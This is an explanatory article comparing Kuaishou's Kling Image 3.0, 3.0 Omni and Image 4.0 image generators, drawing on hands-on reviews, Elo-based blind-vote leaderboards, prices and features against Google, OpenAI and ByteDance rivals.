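Kling AI put video first in its publicity, promising "stronger consistency in AI video generation" in one version of the launch release. The Decoder covered the image functions in one sentence, which mentioned 4K output, the continuous shooting mode and "more cinematic visuals". It also pointed readers to Theoretically Media's early-access video, but reported nothing from it about still images.

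Two weeks after the launch, Overchat AI described the image model as "flying under the radar" because everyone was talking about the video generator. Overchat AI is a reseller and had a reason to present the model as overlooked, but the rest of the coverage supports its claim.

One exception was *Kling 3.0 brings enhanced realism, 2K/4K output, multimodal video*, a news item by Paul on the software directory AlternativeTo. It listed Image Series Mode and 4K stills before the video functions, but included no tests of any features.

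Some sites confuse Kling's image and video models. LLM Stats' comparison page *Best AI Image Editor* lists Image 3.0 Omni among image editors but calls it "Kuaishou's video model" and praises its motion. Readers looking for reviews can check whether the reviewer made still images, since "Kling 3.0" and "3.0 Omni" usually refer to video.

### Hands-on tests of the 3.0 image models

Overchat AI's review is one of the few that tested still images. The reviewer made a portrait, a car poster, a film poster and a menu, then compared the model with Google's Nano Banana Pro and xAI's Grok Imagine.

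The car had realistic reflections and strong contrast, and the film poster had a bold layout. The weakness was lettering. The reviewer first called short text fine, but mentioned typos "even in relatively short prompts" in the conclusion.

Against Nano Banana Pro, Overchat AI found Kling's pictures more vibrant, like good iPhone photos, while Google's looked more like film. It preferred Google's model overall, for two reasons:

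- **Editing by conversation.** The user can describe a change, look at the result and ask for another, over several turns.
- **Lettering.** Google's model could fill whole pages with almost perfect text.

Overchat AI preferred Kling to Grok Imagine for print because Grok's maximum resolution was lower. It also called Kling faster and cheaper than its rivals, but gave no times or prices.

The review doesn't report how many attempts each picture took. It also switches between the names Nano Banana Pro, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana 3, so it isn't clear which Google model produced which result. It gives a limit of three reference images, while Kling's documentation allows ten. The lower limit may have applied only to Overchat AI's own service.

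The most detailed Chinese-language tests of Kling's stills are of Image 4.0, discussed below.

### How blind-vote rankings work

A blind vote avoids the problem of one reviewer's taste. *Image Generators in the Arena*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the method that the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced:

1. The site picks two models at random and gives both the same prompt.
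2. A visitor sees the prompt and the two images, but not the names of the models.
3. The visitor chooses the image that matches the prompt better.
4. The site uses many such votes to calculate a rating for each model.

The rating is called Elo, after a system for ranking chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will win. In the standard version, the expected share of votes for model A against model B is

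E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives about 64%.

After each vote, the classic system adjusts A's rating:

R_A(new) = R_A + K × (S − E)

S is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and K sets how far one vote can move the rating. A surprising win raises the rating more than an expected one. With K set to 10, a model with a 17% chance of winning gains 8.3 points by winning, while one with a 46% chance gains 5.4. Ranking sites can also fit the ratings to all the votes at once, which gives similar results but doesn't depend on the order of the votes.

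A rating is meaningful only relative to the other models on the same board. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 1339 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* in about June 2026. It scores 1171 on a later version, although only two models have overtaken it. Artificial Analysis seems to have set the later scale around FLUX.2 [dev], which has exactly 1000 points with no margin of error, so the lower score probably doesn't mean that GPT Image 2 got worse. Ranks are safer than scores for comparing results from different dates.

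### Where Image 3.0 Omni ranks

The later board, whose newest models date from September 2026, ranks Image 3.0 Omni 90th of 165 models. Artificial Analysis gives it 915 points, plus or minus 7, from 4,279 votes. Allowing for that uncertainty, its true rank is probably between 87th and 97th. The standard Image 3.0 isn't on the board.

Omni scores higher than some well-known models, including Midjourney v7 Alpha, which has 878 points. But it scores lower than Kolors 2.1, an older Kuaishou image model that came out in July 2025 and costs half as much. Kolors 2.1 is 78th with 943 points, plus or minus 9. The two models' margins of error don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On the standard Elo scale, voters would choose Omni over Kolors 2.1 about 46% of the time. Omni may therefore be no better than the older model at making a simple picture from text, although it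 has functions that this vote doesn't test.

The table compares Omni with models from its three main rivals, Google (Nano Banana), OpenAI (GPT Image) and ByteDance (Seedream). The last column is the share of votes that the formula above predicts for Omni against each model.

| Model | Released | Rank | Score | Price per image | Predicted votes for Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 (high) | December 2025 | 9 | 1105 | $0.133 | 25% |
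| Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | 11 | 1100 | $0.134 | 26% |
| Seedream 4.5 | December 2025 | 25 | 1023 | $0.040 | 35% |
| Nano Banana 2 | February 2026 | 6 | 1124 | $0.067 | 23% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | February 2026 | 37 | 1009 | $0.035 | 37% |
| **Image 3.0 Omni** | **February 2026** | **90** | **915** | **$0.028** | |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | July 2026 | 15 | 1079 | $0.090 | 28% |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max) | September 2026 | 1 | 1195 | $0.211 | 17% |

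Omni was already behind its main rivals at launch. Voters would usually prefer all three rivals from late 2025 and both of those released in the same month as Omni. Even against the top model, the formula predicts that voters would choose Omni's picture about one time in six.

OpenAI and Microsoft models held the top five places on Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* in September. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led with 1181 points from 17,423 votes.

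Arena, formerly LMArena, runs similar blind votes. For the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that ByteDance's new Seedream 5.5 entered the image ranking in 11th place with 1296 points, the highest of any Chinese model. This means that no Kling image model was in the top 11. Arena also compares scores with prices for editing with several images, and the models with the best scores for their price come from OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta.

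LLM Stats' *Kling v3 Omni Image* describes another vote that includes Omni. Each model's score is its estimated strength (μ) minus three times the uncertainty (σ), so a model with few votes starts low. But the site shows results for a category once it has three votes, which is too few to choose a model by.

### What the rankings leave out

A vote between two single images can't measure the two functions that set Omni apart from Image 3.0, image series and 4K output. Voters see only one picture from each model, so they can't judge whether a character stays the same across six. The vote is also a poor test of 4K detail. Artificial Analysis bases its prices on images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, and voters who compare two pictures side by side on a phone or laptop can't judge how either would look as a poster.

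The text-to-image vote also leaves out reference images. A shop that wants its own handbag in a picture needs a model that copies the clasp and logo correctly, but a voter who has never seen the bag can't check this. Editing leaderboards come closer to testing this, although a voter may still prefer an attractive result to an accurate one. IT之家 likewise says that Arena scores show what users like and aren't an absolute test of ability.

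*Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports on a test by the image company Everypixel in which 13 production professionals compared leading models. They found that no model was best for everything. GPT Image 2 was good for precise commercial work but slow, Qwen Image 2 suited controlled editing, and Nano Banana 2 was useful for trying ideas quickly. GPT Image 2 also ranked above photographs overall, but had no clear advantage over them in direct comparisons. Rebules doesn't highlight any of Kling's models.

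For a user choosing between Omni and a rival, a small test on real work is more useful than a difference of a few places on a leaderboard. Ten prompts from past jobs, with the same references for each model, would cost $0.28 in Omni. Someone who doesn't know which model made each picture should choose the usable ones.

### Price and functions compared with rivals

Omni has a low list price of $0.028 per image, but the cost of a usable image matters more, because it includes failed attempts. If Nano Banana Pro gets a picture right the first time, for $0.134, Omni is still cheaper as long as it succeeds within four attempts, which cost $0.112. If Seedream 4.5 gets it right the first time, for $0.040, Omni is cheaper only if it also succeeds the first time, since two attempts cost $0.056. These figures exclude the time someone spends checking the failed images.

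The prices in the table are for 1K images. Kling charges the same for 2K, so Omni is better value than it appears in the table for anyone who needs the higher resolution.

Some other models are now both cheaper than Omni and rated higher by voters. Meta's Muse Image costs $0.010 on Artificial Analysis' list and has 1112 points, while Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6-Flash costs $0.0195 and has 1105. xAI's first grok-imagine-image, which was released before Omni, also costs less and has more points, at $0.020 and 1020. A low price alone is therefore a weak reason to choose Omni for single images.

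Quality settings also affect price comparisons. Artificial Analysis lists a price of about $0.21 for GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst at its maximum setting, while Arena lists $0.06 for a model of the same name. The most useful price for a buyer is the one for the setting and size they plan to use.

Nano Banana Pro also offered direct 4K output when Kling's models launched, according to Overchat AI. The better reasons to use Omni are its series mode and its saved elements, which also work in Kling's video models. These save work for people who already make videos with Kling. Overchat AI's test suggests that other generators were already better in February for making a single poster with a lot of text.

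ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 has since added functions that Omni lacks. In *可灵为何开始发力“图片”？*, 陈 (2026) reports that it can produce images with transparent backgrounds, which designers can place over other artwork. It also supports 4K and is meant to be more stable over several rounds of editing.

### Which platforms offer the image models

Developers can use Omni through several resellers, including Replicate, fal.ai, Runware and Alibaba Cloud. LLM Stats tracks the first two, which both charge $0.028 per image, the same as Kling. It labels the model's licence "non-commercial", but Kling's paid plans allow commercial use. A business should rely on the terms of the service it buys from.

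A model can be widely available without being widely used, because resellers can add it to their catalogues at little cost. Adobe is a more selective partner, and its Kling AI page describes Kling as a video generator.

Kling doesn't appear to have published the number of images, users or sales for its image models, and the available figures cover the whole business. *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*, an article by 杨 on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Kling's annualised revenue passed $500 million in March 2026. Quarterly growth then slowed from 300% to 200%. Most of Kling's models make video, so these figures don't show how much demand there is for Image 3.0 or Omni.

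### What Kling Image 4.0 changed

Kling launched Image 4.0 on 17 November 2026, on its website and through the API. 陈 sees the launch as a response to pressure in the video market. According to figures 陈 cites for May 2026, ByteDance's Seedance had more than 80% of the text-to-video market by daily computing use, while Kling had about 14%. Images cost less to generate than video and have more uses. They can also bring in customers for video, since many productions settle the characters and shots in still images before generating video.

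| | Image 3.0 Omni | Image 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest resolution | 4K | 8K |
| Images in a connected set | 2 to 9 | Up to 10 |
| Prompt length | 2,500 characters | 15,000 tokens |
| Text inside an image | No stated limit | Up to 2,000 characters |
| Main method | Diffusion | Autoregressive |

The biggest technical difference is the change of method. Kling AI's *Meet Kling Image 4.0* (2026) describes "a single autoregressive framework" for understanding and generating images. An autoregressive model makes an image as a sequence of pieces, predicting each one from the prompt and the pieces before it, much as a chatbot writes text, while a diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. 毕 (2026) reports in *首发实测Kling Image 4.0* that one transformer handles both tasks, and that Kling chose this over joining a language model to a diffusion model. The idea is that a model that understands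 a complicated request should also draw it better.

The 8K output is mainly useful for large prints and heavy cropping. If its images are twice as wide and tall as Omni's 4K ones, a 24 × 36 inch poster would have about 277 dots per inch, compared with 139 at 4K. Kling AI (2026) calls the output native 8K and an industry first. As with Omni's 4K images, "native" doesn't rule out a built-in step that enlarges a smaller picture.

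Kling added more than 70 preset fonts for lettering and lets users upload an example of a font to copy. TechNode's *Kuaishou launches Kling Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (2026) reports support for seven languages. Users can also change the words or font in a finished image. According to Kling AI's release, they can edit text and pictures on separate layers in long product pages, so they can change a price without altering the product photo.

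For **image sets**, the model first plans the contents of the whole set. According to 杨 (2026), in *可灵AI发布全新Kling Image 4.0，AA榜单排名超越Nano Banana* on the news site DoNews, it plans a sequence of shots with different framing for a story, a choice of angles and selling points for a product, and a page structure for a presentation. Laguilles (2026), in *Kling launches Image 4.0 with native 8K generation*, adds that Kling promotes the sets as a starting point for video. A full set of ten images matches the ten keyframes that the Kling 4.0 video model accepts.

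Kling also offers more than 110 preset colour styles, and the model can make one very long image for a product page or website design.

### Reviews and rankings of Image 4.0

毕 tested the model for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi on a wide range of tasks. The results were mostly good, but the review also names several faults:

| Task | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8K portrait of a young woman | Hair, skin and clothing kept their detail when enlarged | The woman and her surroundings didn't look completely real |
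| Wedding photo of seven people in new art styles | The composition and the relationships between the people stayed the same | No fault reported |
| Video game hero with new clothes and nunchaku instead of a sword | The new clothes suited the scene | Some details were rough, and the model changed more than it should have |
| Magazine poster with about 400 Chinese characters of body text | The sections were clear, and later changes to fonts and words were precise | Dense text could contain errors, and the design was rather plain |
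| Ten-image mystery about a woman on a night train | Her clothes and appearance were fairly consistent, and the framing varied | No fault reported |
| Ten-image story about an office worker's daydream | The settings and pace varied | Some shots looked like plastic |

The text errors matter because Kling advertises up to 2,000 characters in one image. That figure is a limit on length, so users still have to proofread the text. The review is very favourable and doesn't give the number of attempts, but its two stories are better evidence on image sets than single pictures could be.

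陈 gave Image 4.0 and Seedream 5.5 the same prompt, for an astronaut drinking from a pouch inside a space station:

| Instruction | Image 4.0 | Seedream 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drink from a pouch in the right hand | Correct hand, awkward pose | Correct hand, natural pose |
| Chinese flag on the left arm | On the right arm | Correct |
| Helmet visor tilted back | Out of place and too much like plastic | No fault reported |
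| Side light across the face | Correct | Missing |
| Round window | Correct | Oval |
| Three floating drops of water | Too many | Too many |
| Golden band of light around the Earth | Wrong or missing | Wrong or missing |

陈 gave Seedream a small lead, mainly for a more realistic face and movement. The two models followed the instructions about equally well. One prompt is not enough to rank them, especially since another attempt might put the flag on the correct arm.

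Other Chinese coverage was positive. 雷峰网's *当 Kling Image 4.0 自己出设计方案，生图的门槛又变了！* presented the model as a sign that AI can now complete a whole set of designs by itself. 陈 was more sceptical about its commercial prospects because users often make images and videos on the same platform, so someone who prefers ByteDance's video model has little reason to move to Kling for images of similar quality.

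Kling's press release says only that a preview version has "a leading position" on Artificial Analysis and is third for user interface design. The DoNews report and Laguilles both give an overall rank of sixth, and Laguilles names Nano Banana 2.1 and Muse Image among the models below it. Neither gives a score or the number of votes.

If the rank is right, Image 4.0 is a large improvement on Omni. Sixth place on the September board had 1124 points, 209 more than Omni, which means voters would prefer the higher model about 77% of the time. The board has changed since then, so this is only a rough guide.

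Seedream 5.5 was the highest Chinese model in Arena's late November ranking, in 11th place, so that ranking doesn't confirm a similar position for Kling. It doesn't disprove Kling's claim either, because the two sites have different voters and Arena adds a new model only after the model has received enough votes. Image 4.0 had been out for less than two weeks at the time.

### Whether the 3.0 models are still available

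Image 3.0 and Image 3.0 Omni still seem to be available. Kling AI's announcement of Image 4.0 links to the user guides for both, and Kling has kept older image models in its API, including Image O1 and kling-v1.

Image 4.0 is the better model to try first for a new project that needs a lot of text, a very large print or a set of ten images. For a project already under way, it may be safer to stay with Omni. The two models use different methods, so even with the same prompt and references, a replacement image from 4.0 could change a character's look and might not match the rest of the set. A developer who depends on Omni should save the finished images and references in case Kling later withdraws the model.
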